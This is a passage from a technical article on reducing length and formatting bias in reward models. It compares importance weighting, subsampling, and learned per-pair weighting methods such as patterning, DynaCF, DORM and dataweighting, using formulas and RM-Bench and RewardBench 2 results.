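|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 180 | 220 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 50–99 | 180 | 90 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 100–199 | 140 | 50 | 0.68 | 1.90 |
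| 200–399 | 90 | 20 | 0.61 | 2.75 |
| 400 or more | 30 | 0 | 0.50 | no pairs |

With several features, a classifier can replace the bins. The logistic regression from the audit already gives a probability for each pair, and it can handle a dozen features at once, far more than subsampling can balance. Puli and colleagues similarly note for image data that grouping examples by the exact value of a high-dimensional feature typically puts at most one example in each group, but a model can still estimate the probability of the label.

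The classifier must not estimate the probability for a pair that it trained on. A flexible classifier could memorise the labels and give each observed label a probability near 1, so every weight would be about 0.5 and the correction would vanish. Cross-fitting avoids this. The developer splits the prompts into five groups, trains the classifier on four, computes the weights for the fifth, and repeats this until every pair has a weight. Zhang and colleagues did this with random forests, and Puli and colleagues also used cross-fitting.

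The probabilities also have to be calibrated. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time among some pairs, but the classifier predicts 95%. The pairs that the shorter response won get a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 instead of 2.5, and the others get 0.53. The shorter response now wins 83% of the total weight, so a bias towards length has become a slightly stronger bias against it. To catch this, the developer can repeat the audit on the weighted data. The regression coefficients should all be close to zero, and the weighted win rate should be close to half in every bin.

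The classifier can also take prompt type as an input. Without it, weighting shifts the mix of prompts much as subsampling does. The longer answer wins in 63.1% of RLCD's pairs, so those pairs would get a weight of 0.79, and pairs where the shorter answer wins would get 1.36. A type of prompt on which longer answers win 90% of the time would then lose 15% of its total weight, and one on which they win 20% of the time would gain 24%. If the classifier includes prompt type and estimates each type's win rate correctly, each type keeps its original total. For types where the preference for length is legitimate, the developer can set every weight to 1.

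### Effective sample size

Weighting discards nothing, but unequal weights make the training average noisier. If each pair contributes a value with variance $s^2$, the variance of the weighted average is $s^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ pairs has variance $s^2/m$. The effective sample size is the $m$ that makes the two equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

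For $n$ pairs with longer-wins rate $p$, the weights add up to $n$. Their squares add up to

$$np\left(\frac{0.5}{p}\right)^2 + n(1-p)\left(\frac{0.5}{1-p}\right)^2 = \frac{n}{4}\left(\frac1p + \frac1{1-p}\right) = \frac{n}{4p(1-p)}$$

so the effective sample size is $4p(1-p)\,n$. Subsampling keeps $2(1-p)\,n$ pairs when $p$ is above one half. Treating each dataset as a single bin gives:

| | Longer-wins rate | Weighting: effective share | Subsampling: share kept |
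|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 99% | 89% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 96% | 81% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 93% | 74% |
| Invented example | 70% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B pairs | 87% | 45% | 26% |
| Invented example | 90% | 36% | 20% |

The ratio between the last two columns is $2p$, so weighting gives at most twice as much effective data as subsampling, and about 10% to 25% more when the imbalance is mild. In the five-bin example, leaving out the last row, weighting gives an effective sample size of 827, while subsampling keeps 680 pairs.

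This advantage is probably smaller in practice. The formula assumes that every pair is equally noisy, but the heavily weighted pairs are the ones a length-biased model gets wrong, and those have the largest gradients. Weighting also adds no new examples of short responses winning. If the longer response wins in 90% of pairs, 1,000 pairs contain only 100 such examples, whichever correction the developer uses.

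Weighting also amplifies wrong labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of pairs at random, and the longer response appears to win 900 out of 1,000. About 47 of the 100 apparent wins for the shorter response are then mistakes, because the longer response should have won in far more pairs. Each of those mistakes gets a weight of 5, so wrong labels make up 24% of the total weight, up from 5% of the pairs. Subsampling raises their share just as much. The problem is smaller if annotators' errors mostly favour the longer response, because the mistakes are then mainly in pairs that get less weight.

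### Clipping and normalising

A pair whose label had an estimated probability of 0.02 gets a weight of 25, and a few such pairs can dominate a training batch. Clipping limits this by capping the weights. If the longer response wins 950 of 1,000 pairs, those pairs each get a weight of 0.53, the other 50 each get a weight of 10, and the effective sample size is 190. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective sample size to 372, but the pairs won by the longer response then have two thirds of the total weight. Clipping therefore brings back some of the bias, mostly where the imbalance was worst.

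A developer can instead weight each pair by the probability of the label that did not occur. If the longer response has a 70% chance of winning, a win for it gets a weight of 0.3 and a win for the shorter response gets 0.7. The ratio is the same as before, so the two sides still balance, but no weight can exceed 1. Statisticians call these overlap weights. They reduce the influence of lopsided bins, much as subsampling does, so the developer gains stability but loses some coverage of large length gaps.

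After clipping, or with overlap weights, the average weight is no longer 1. Dividing all the weights by their average keeps the overall size of the loss comparable to that of an ordinary training run. The average over the whole dataset works better than the average within each small batch, because a heavy pair raises its own batch's average and would lose some of its influence when divided by it.

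### Overlap

Epidemiologists have long used the same idea, which they call inverse propensity weighting. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80% of their older patients and 20% of their younger ones. Comparing treated with untreated patients would confuse the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received gives the treated and untreated groups the same mix of ages. For preference pairs, the style difference corresponds to age and the label to treatment. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) derives weights for text classifiers this way.

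The method requires overlap, meaning both treatments must occur at every age. In preference data, both labels must occur at every style difference. The last row of the binned example violates this condition, and weighting can't supply the missing pairs. At a weight of 0.5, the 30 existing pairs still teach the model to prefer very long answers, and a weight of zero drops them, as subsampling does. If those pairs matter, the developer needs new ones with the missing label.

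Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show how a lack of overlap affects reward models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They used an extended version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which every pair has two labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the original dataset, annotators judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and provocative ones for harmlessness, so the prompt type always matches the objective. They built training sets of 30,000 examples in which prompt type and objective matched between 50% and 100% of the time, and tested the models on examples where the two did not match, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness.

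| Share of training examples that match | Basic model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The basic model receives the objective as an extra input. The adversarial model has a separate output for each objective, and its training discourages it from encoding which objective applies. This design helped when at least a tenth of the examples did not match, but it did slightly worse than the basic model when all of them matched.

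The experiment is only indirect evidence about weighting, because it compares model designs rather than weights and its confounder is the annotator's objective rather than style. But weighting has the same limit, since no weights could make objective and prompt type independent with 100% matching. With 90% matching, weights of 0.56 and 5 would make them independent, for an effective sample size of 10,800.

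Overlap can also exist but be too thin. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labeled UltraFeedback pairs based on truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two qualities. Models trained at zero correlation were 64.5% accurate on pairs where the qualities conflicted, compared with 57.8% for models trained at a correlation of 0.9. Under their simplified model of the data, the qualities conflict in half of all pairs at zero correlation but in only 14% at 0.9. The conflicting pairs show which quality matters more, and an importance weight would have to rely heavily on them.

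Combining the weights with a model that predicts the outcome can reduce the resulting noise. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) does this for ratings of single texts. It applies the weights only to the difference between each rating and its prediction, which lowers the variance if the predictions are good and there are enough of them. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct. The paper's weights are known exactly because the annotators received texts at random. A developer who estimates weights from style counts has no guarantee that they are correct.

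### Why weights can fade in large networks

Importance weights can stop working if a network trains for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear effect on the share of images classified as dogs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect also faded in a similar experiment.

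It happens when a network can classify every training example correctly. It can then keep lowering the loss by making all its scores more extreme. For an example that the network gets right by a large margin $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

so a weight of 5 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 1.6. That matters when margins are around 1 and hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this effect.

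*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* shows that weighting to correct for spurious features can work worse in larger networks. The researchers trained networks to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities and weighted each group by the inverse of its size. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test photographs in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. The large networks appear to have used the spurious feature, gender, for most photographs and memorised the exceptions. Once a network has memorised an exception, the loss on that example is close to zero, so a large weight changes little.

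The effect of subsampling doesn't fade this way, because the network doesn't train on the discarded examples. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling had a lasting effect on their networks, and the celebrity study found it much more effective than weighting for large networks. However, Idrissi and colleagues found that weighting by group worked about as well as subsampling when they chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the worst group, which can stop training before the effect of the weights fades. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalising large parameters also restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not.

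This problem affects reward models much less if they train for one epoch, a single pass over the data. Each pair then updates the model once, before the model can memorise it, and its full weight applies to that update. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the results for extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four.

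Reward models also tend to fit their training data poorly. After five epochs, Singhal and colleagues' models were still unsure about most pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's basic models, trained for up to ten epochs, ranked only 69% to 80% of their training examples correctly across datasets. Those were small networks on top of a frozen language model, and fine-tuning a whole language model for several epochs could fit the data much more closely. A developer who needs several epochs can measure the length–reward correlation after each one. If it rises back towards its uncorrected value, the weights are losing their effect and subsampling is the safer choice.

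### A length-only weighting that overshot

Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence that weights can have a large effect in one epoch. They trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork pairs with weights based only on length, as a baseline for patterning, their own weighting method. They measured the results on RM-Bench and on RewardBench 2, whose prompts and responses are independent of the training data.

| | Ordinary training | Length-only weights | Change, in points |
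|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 46.3% | −41.3 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.0% | 66.7% | −3.3 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.0% | 72.0% | +30.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.0% | 64.6% | −9.4 |

The ordinary model was 45.6 points more accurate when style favoured the correct response, whereas the retrained model was 25.7 points less accurate, so the weights had reversed the bias. Normal accuracy, where style is matched, fell only slightly, which suggests that the model kept most of its ability to judge content. The larger drop on RewardBench 2 shows that retraining also reduced accuracy outside RM-Bench's artificial rewrites.

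These were not the weights derived above. Let $\zeta$ be the chosen response's lead in words, measured in standard deviations from the average lead. For pairs with $\zeta$ between −1 and 1, the weight was about

$$0.97 - 2.47\,\zeta$$

and all other pairs kept a weight of 1. The weight is 3.4 at the lower end of that range and −1.5 at the upper end, and it becomes negative once $\zeta$ passes 0.39. In their main method, Wang and colleagues handle a negative weight by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. If they did the same here, the model learned from many pairs that the longer response should have lost, even though annotators had preferred it. An importance weight of 0.5/p is always positive and never falls below 0.5.

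The result also comes from a single run with no tuning. Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether a simple length rule could match their own method, so they used the same weight strength for both. They note that a different strength might give a better balance. If the gap between Easy and Hard changed in proportion to the strength, about 64% of the strength they used would have closed it, but they did not test this.

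Importance weights might even have strengthened this model's length bias. As already noted, one version of the Skywork data produced a model that rewarded length even though its chosen responses are shorter on average. If the shorter response also wins more often in the version that Wang and colleagues used, the 0.5/p formula would give more weight to pairs that the longer response won, which would probably make the model favour length more. A developer would then have to choose weights based on the trained model's behaviour instead of the win rate.

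## Weights computed from each pair's effect on a biased benchmark

The length-only weights served as a baseline for patterning, a method that computes weights from the trained model's behaviour instead of style counts. Wang and colleagues applied it to reward models in September 2026. They estimate how each training pair affects a model's losses on RM-Bench, then raise the weights of pairs that would narrow the gap between Easy and Hard, lower the weights of pairs that would widen it, and retrain. The developer needs a benchmark that measures the bias, but doesn't have to name the feature that causes it.

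### From a trained model to one weight per pair

1. Train an ordinary reward model with every pair weighted equally.
2. Collect several hundred slightly different versions of this model, with parameters close to the original, that still fit the training data well.
3. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and the average loss on each RM-Bench split.
4. From the way these losses vary together, estimate how each split's loss would change if a given pair counted for more.
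5. Choose how the split losses should change, and solve for the weights that would produce that change.
6. Go back to the original language model and train a new reward model with those weights.

Wang and colleagues removed 2,504 Skywork pairs whose two responses became identical when truncated, which left 74,508. For step 2, they kept training the finished model with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adding random noise to every update and a pull back towards the starting point. They took 100 versions of the model from each of four such runs.

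The estimate in step 4 is the pair's susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small push. Let $\phi_i$ be the loss on split $i$, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ the average training loss. Across the sampled versions,

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big)$$

If the versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well also tend to have a low Hard loss, more weight on that pair favours those versions and should lower the Hard loss. The covariance is then positive, so the susceptibility is negative. A negative susceptibility always means that more weight on the pair lowers the loss on that split.

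The susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with one row per split and one column per pair. The developer writes the desired change in the losses as a list $d\mu$, such as "Easy up by 2, Normal down by 1, Hard down by 2". Many different sets of weights would produce this change, because there are only three splits and tens of thousands of pairs. Inverting the matrix with a pseudo-inverse picks the set that departs least from equal weights, measured by the sum of squared changes:

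$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\chi_j^{\top}\big(\chi\chi^{\top}\big)^{-1} d\mu$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the weight of pair $j$, $\chi_j$ is its column of the matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

### A case with four pairs

An invented dataset has four pairs and only two splits, Easy and Hard. The target is to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1.

| Training pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Score | Weight, α = 1 | Weight, α = 3 |
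|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long right answer beats short wrong one | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Short right answer beats long wrong one | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Similar styles, correct label | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Similar styles, mistaken label | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix $\chi\chi^\top$ has 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by its inverse divides by 4. The first pair's score is (−1 × 1 + 1 × −1)/4 = −0.5. When the losses on two splits tend to rise and fall together, the matrix is not diagonal, and its inverse enlarges the scores of pairs that push those losses in opposite directions.

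The mistaken label keeps its full weight because it raises both losses equally and the target depends only on the difference between them. If the target were to lower the Hard loss by 1, the four scores would be −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25, and the mistaken label would lose weight too. The same calculation can therefore remove bias or noise, depending on the target.

### Negative weights

At α = 3 the first pair gets a weight of −0.5. Training with a negative weight would lower the loss when the model ranks the pair incorrectly, and the loss would keep falling as the scores moved further apart. Wang and colleagues avoid this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses and using a weight of +0.5.

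The swap, which Wang and colleagues call a heuristic, is not equivalent to the negative weight. If the originally chosen response leads by $f$ points, the swapped pair pulls $e^{f}$ times as hard as the negative weight would have. This factor is 7.4 at a lead of 2, and about a seventh once the model has reversed the ranking and the lead is −2. The swap therefore acts most strongly on pairs where the model scores the annotators' choice far above the other response, and is weak once the model has reversed that ranking.

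The size of the correction also departs from the theory, which holds only for small changes in weight. At the strength used for the main result, the theory predicts that the Easy loss will rise by about 2 and the Hard loss will fall by about 2, changes comparable to the losses themselves. The paper uses the calculation only for the direction of the change and chooses α by trial.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

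The three-part target quoted above is Easy +2, Normal −1 and Hard −2, with α = 250. The fifteen-part target treats five kinds of prompt separately: chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests that call for a refusal, and benign requests that sound alarming. For each kind, it raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss by the same amount, and leaves the Normal loss unchanged. Wang and colleagues also report a milder three-part target, with Easy +4, Normal −1, Hard −2 and α = 100. All figures are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, and the brackets show changes from ordinary training.

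| | Ordinary training | Three-part target | Milder three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% (−14.0) | 80.8% (−6.8) | 82.0% (−5.6) |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% (−1.5) | 69.8% (−0.8) | 71.2% (+0.6) |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% (+14.2) | 51.5% (+9.2) | 52.6% (+10.2) |
| Easy minus Hard, in points | 45.2 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 29.4 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% (−0.4) | 67.4% (+0.5) | 68.6% (+1.7) |
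| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% (−1.4) | 77.2% (−0.2) | 73.1% (−4.3) |

The three-part target closed more than 60% of the gap between Easy and Hard without making the model more accurate overall. The model gained about as much accuracy on Hard as it lost on Easy, which is roughly what should happen when a model stops using a shortcut and learns nothing new in its place. The standard error of the Hard gain is 1.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

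On these figures, the fifteen-part target is hard to recommend over the milder three-part one. Both leave the same gap, and the fifteen-part target scores 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench but 4.1 points lower on RewardBench 2, whose prompts were not used to compute the weights. The number of swapped labels may explain the lower RewardBench 2 score. The fifteen-part target gave negative weights to 18.1% of the pairs, or about 13,500, compared with 5.3% for the main three-part target. Nobody has tested this explanation.

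The gains were also uneven. RM-Bench's overall score gives chat, code, mathematics and safety equal weight, although only 129 of the 1,327 prompts are chat. With the three-part target, Hard accuracy on chat rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, which accounts for 9.0 of the 14.2 points gained. On code it rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%. The fifteen-part target emphasized code most but raised Hard accuracy there by only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2. Perhaps Skywork has too few code pairs in which the plainer answer is preferred.

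### What the weights respond to

The weights reflect more than response length, even though RM-Bench varies length and Markdown. For the three-part target, the correlation between a pair's weight and how many more words the chosen response has than the rejected one is −0.228, so a linear function of that difference would account for about 5% of the variation in the weights. This somewhat understates the connection, because the relationship is not linear, and pairs with extreme length gaps do not get extreme weights. The other information in the patterning weights evidently matters, because the length-only weights had the same overall strength and overshot badly. For the fifteen-part target, the correlation with length almost disappears.

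The weights do not seem to correct for formatting separately from length. Their correlations with numbered lists, bullet points and headers were between −0.06 and −0.08 across the whole dataset, but between −0.02 and +0.01 among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words. A developer worried mainly about Markdown would need a target that isolates it.

Skywork combines several smaller datasets, and comparing their average weights is one way to check the method. One of them, OffsetBias, consists of pairs built to counter style bias in judges. Its pairs received relatively high fifteen-part weights on average, although the calculation included no information identifying them as debiasing data.

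The same weights also reduced the influence of Magpie Ultra, which is more worrying. In that dataset, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a raw base model wrote the rejected ones, so most labels are probably right. More weight on these pairs would lower most of the benchmark losses, but it would generally lower the Easy loss more than the Hard loss. A target based on the difference between the two losses therefore favors giving these pairs less weight, even though they teach the model something useful. They make up 30% of the training set, so their lower weight may be another reason for the drop on RewardBench 2.

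### The refusal pairs

The three-part target seriously reduced accuracy on one group of prompts, the 157 in RM-Bench that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. Accuracy on the Easy versions of these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, close to chance. Normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points, while Hard accuracy rose by 14.2.

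A helpful answer is usually much longer than a one-line refusal, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the weights had suppressed training pairs of the same shape. They searched the responses for phrases such as "I must decline" and compared average weights:

| Which response is a refusal | Pairs | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68,510 | 0.99 |
| Only the chosen one | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected one | 3,466 | 0.51 |
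| Both | 148 | 0.88 |

The low average in the third row came mostly from pairs with a large length gap. The 2,112 pairs whose chosen response had more than twice as many words as the refusal had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 1.07 for pairs whose chosen response was no longer than the refusal.

In one of the 2,112 pairs, the prompt asks how two characters in a wilderness story would quietly put out a campfire. The chosen response describes them covering the coals with dirt and wet leaves, and the rejected one declines to help. Such a pair trains a reward model not to favour needless refusals. But 27.3% of the pairs, nearly 580, had negative weights, so their chosen and rejected responses were swapped and the model was trained to prefer the refusal.

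Length explains only part of this. Wang and colleagues also looked at 10,153 pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long as the rejected one, but the rejected one was not a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.56, against 0.97 for the whole dataset, so about 60% of the drop to 0.27 is associated with length and the rest is specific to refusals. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the harmless prompts with suspicious wording in the safety dataset WildGuard.

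To test the explanation, they reset those 2,112 weights to 1, left all the others alone, and retrained with five seeds.

| Change from ordinary training, in points | Patterning weights | Refusal pairs reset to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign but alarming prompts, Easy | −44.1 | −13.3 |
| Benign but alarming prompts, Normal | −16.8 | −4.5 |
| Benign but alarming prompts, Hard | +14.2 | +17.9 |
| All prompts, Easy | −14.0 | −10.9 |
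| All prompts, Hard | +14.2 | +14.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Changing the weights of under 3% of the pairs removed about 70% of the damage and did no harm elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence than the average weights because it comes from retraining, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of refusals from the effect of length. A further run could reset the weights of 2,112 equally suppressed pairs that contain no refusals. If accuracy on these prompts recovered just as much, the cause would be the general penalty on long answers.

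The reset also looks like a better repair than the fifteen-part target. That target almost eliminated the problem, leaving a loss of 1.7 points on the Easy versions, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score three times as much as the reset did. With either repair, someone has to notice the failure first. Here it was visible in accuracy by prompt type but not in the overall Normal score, which fell by only 1.5 points.

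### Transfer and cost

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, before any retraining. Wang and colleagues trained other models with the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B to see whether a developer could do this estimation once and reuse the results.

| Model trained with the weights | Three-part: Easy / Hard / RewardBench 2 | Fifteen-part: Easy / Hard / RewardBench 2 |
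|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 / +16.0 / −3.2 | −9.3 / +8.3 / −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 / +14.2 / −1.4 | −5.6 / +10.2 / −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 / +13.6 / −2.2 | −1.1 / +6.7 / −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 / +2.8 / −0.6 | −3.9 / +1.9 / −4.8 |

The weights worked almost as well on a model three times the size of the one that produced them, so a developer could reasonably compute them on a smaller model from the same family as the one it plans to release. On Llama, the 2.8-point gain on Hard has a standard error of 1.6 and could be due to chance. The fifteen-part weights lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points and brought almost no benefit. The weights evidently reflect how Gemma models learn from these pairs as well as the pairs themselves.

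Methods that don't change the training data can require far less computation. Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, which needs no retraining because it suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model while the model scores responses. On a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM lowered Easy accuracy by 5.5 points, raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 and raised the overall score by 1.6. These figures are nearly identical to those of the fifteen-part target on Gemma, though the comparison is rough because the reward models differ.

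### The benchmark as both target and test

Wang and colleagues used all 1,327 RM-Bench prompts both to define the bias that the weights were meant to remove and to measure how much of it remained. They also used RM-Bench to choose among possible targets and strengths.

Memorisation is unlikely because the new reward model never trains on an RM-Bench response, and the benchmark affects the weights only through three or fifteen average losses. The greater danger is that the weights fit the particular style differences in RM-Bench. GPT-4o wrote all its concise and plain-text responses, and a correction tuned to those rewrites may work less well against the padding that a policy learns to produce during reinforcement learning.

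Computing the weights from half the prompts and testing on the other half would settle the question of memorisation. But GPT-4o rewrote both halves, so finding out whether the weights work beyond GPT-4o's style would require a test with style differences from another source.

RewardBench 2 is only a partial safeguard, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their targets and so treat it as a validation set. It also measures general accuracy rather than reliance on style. Its results show how much patterning reduced that accuracy, but they can't confirm that the bias decreased outside RM-Bench.

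### Other learned weights and what they optimise

Several other methods learn weights from a model's behaviour, but most have a different goal. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lowers the weight of pairs whose ranking changes when the style of the chosen response changes. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), whose method is called dataweighting, adjust weights to reduce the loss on a trusted validation set. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) deletes the pairs that appear to raise the loss on such a set.

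| Method | What determines the weight | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Patterning | Effect on the Easy and Hard losses of a style benchmark | Bias |
| DynaCF | Change in the model's scores when only style changes | Bias |
| DORM | Uncertainty, disagreement with the label, and validation loss | Noise and general accuracy |
| Dataweighting | Loss on a small trusted set from the target domain | Noise and fit to the domain |
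| Influence-based pruning | Estimated effect on validation loss | Noise |

#### DynaCF

DynaCF measures bias one pair at a time, without a benchmark. Before training, a program makes edited copies of each chosen response. It strips Markdown, removes repeated sentences and stock phrases, and shortens the response if it is much longer than the rejected one. The program discards copies that share too few words with the original, and for mathematics and code it also discards any copy that is missing a number from the original.

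During training, the current reward model scores the original and the copies. Let $m$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one and $m'_k$ the lead of copy $k$. The pair's sensitivity $s$ is the average of $|m - m'_k|$, plus a penalty that grows with the share of copies that lose to the rejected response. The weight is

$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

If the chosen response leads by 0.8 and its only edited copy, which has no headers, leads by 0.3, then $s$ and the weight are both 0.5. A pair whose lead barely changes after editing keeps a weight near 1, however long the chosen response is. In principle, this separates legitimate length from padding, which a rule based on word counts cannot do.

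Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 68.0% |

Unlike patterning, DynaCF raised accuracy on Hard without lowering it on Easy, with only about 12% training overhead. RM-Bench is also a fairer test of DynaCF because the method doesn't use it to compute the weights, although Liu and colleagues compared settings such as the minimum weight by their benchmark scores.

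DynaCF kept Easy accuracy at 91% but left a large gap between Easy and Hard accuracy. The gap shrank from 50.0 to 41.1 points on the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36.0 on the larger, whereas patterning's three-part target cut it from 45.2 to 17.0. The models became more accurate with DynaCF but kept most of their dependence on style. One reason may be that its weights never exceed 1, so pairs in which the plainer response won gain influence only as others lose it. DynaCF also edits only chosen responses, so it cannot detect a pair with a rejected response whose score comes from its style.

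Hard accuracy depended heavily on when and how often Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities. Computing them once, before training, gave the 4B model an accuracy of 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates raised accuracy steadily to 50.0%. Liu and colleagues explain that the sensitivities cannot show which pairs encourage the shortcut until the model has learned it.

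Despite this result, patterning works with weights that stay fixed throughout retraining, probably because it measures a fully trained model, after the shortcut has formed. DynaCF's experiments did not include fixed weights from a finished model, which would be easy to try.

Adding the edited copies to the training data as extra pairs lowered the average score over three benchmarks from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4, so the copies were more useful as probes than as training data.

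#### DORM

DORM starts from the observation that preference labels contain many mistakes. Its first stage scores each example several times with random parts of the network switched off, and sets an initial weight of

$$w^0 = e^{\,u - \gamma q}$$

where $u$ is the variance of the predictions, $q$ measures how far their average lies from the label, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Uncertain examples gain weight because the model can still learn from them. Examples where the model disagrees with the label lose weight because the label may be wrong. A second stage adjusts the weights to lower the loss on about 3,500 validation examples, with a penalty for moving far from the initial values.

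These weights could worsen a style bias. If the model supplying the predictions already rewards length, a short response with a high rating will look mislabelled. Most of the pairs that Singhal and colleagues' reward models got confidently wrong contained such a response. These weights would reduce the influence of those pairs, whereas importance weights would increase it.

DORM, which assigns weights to whole datasets to save computation, lowered OffsetBias's average weight from 0.16 to 0.06 during training. Zhang and colleagues interpret this drop as the method detecting noisy or unreliable data. Patterning with the fifteen-part target raised the same dataset's weight. The two methods used different data mixtures and models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference is consistent with their different goals. Pairs that contradict the usual link between style and quality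 do little to improve accuracy on validation data where that link still holds.

DORM improves general accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of its parts, the average score on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2) was 85.3% with ordinary training, 86.4% with only the initial weights, 89.1% with only the second stage, and 90.2% with both. The reward model is trained on numerical ratings of several qualities rather than with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the gains may not carry over exactly to preference pairs.

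#### Dataweighting

Dataweighting extends the idea of optimising for a validation set. It calculates the derivative of the loss on a trusted target set with respect to the weight of every training example, through a long stretch of actual training. It then adjusts the weights, continues training, and repeats this over several complete runs. Weights cannot fall below zero, so the method never reverses a label.

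With 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs as the target, a model trained on reweighted human votes from a public chatbot comparison site had a loss of 0.557 on unseen pairs from the same domain, compared with 0.663 for a model trained with equal weights. Scoring both responses equally would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little that applied to this domain. The method also lowered the weights of votes that the site had flagged as coming from bots. But it can overfit. With a target set of 3,000 expert-level prompts, the first few adjustments reduced the loss on unseen pairs and later ones increased it.

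Like patterning weights, these weights transferred from a small model to larger ones in the same family, here from 0.5 billion parameters to 7 billion. The researchers also trained a simple formula to predict a pair's weight from numerical representations of its text. The formula improved training on pairs that were not used to train it, whereas patterning would have to calculate new susceptibilities to weight those pairs.

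The method doesn't target style bias, so if the trusted pairs favour long answers, the weights will too. But the target can be any differentiable measure of the trained model. The paper also optimises how well the reward model ranks chatbots, which raises the rank correlation from 0.541 to 0.625. A developer could instead use the difference between the Easy and Hard losses as the target. That would come close to patterning, but with repeated small corrections instead of one large one.

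#### Influence-based pruning

Influence functions estimate how the loss on chosen validation examples would change if one training pair were given slightly more or less weight. They are closely related to susceptibilities, but they use the curvature of the loss at the trained model, while susceptibilities use a sample of nearby versions of that model.

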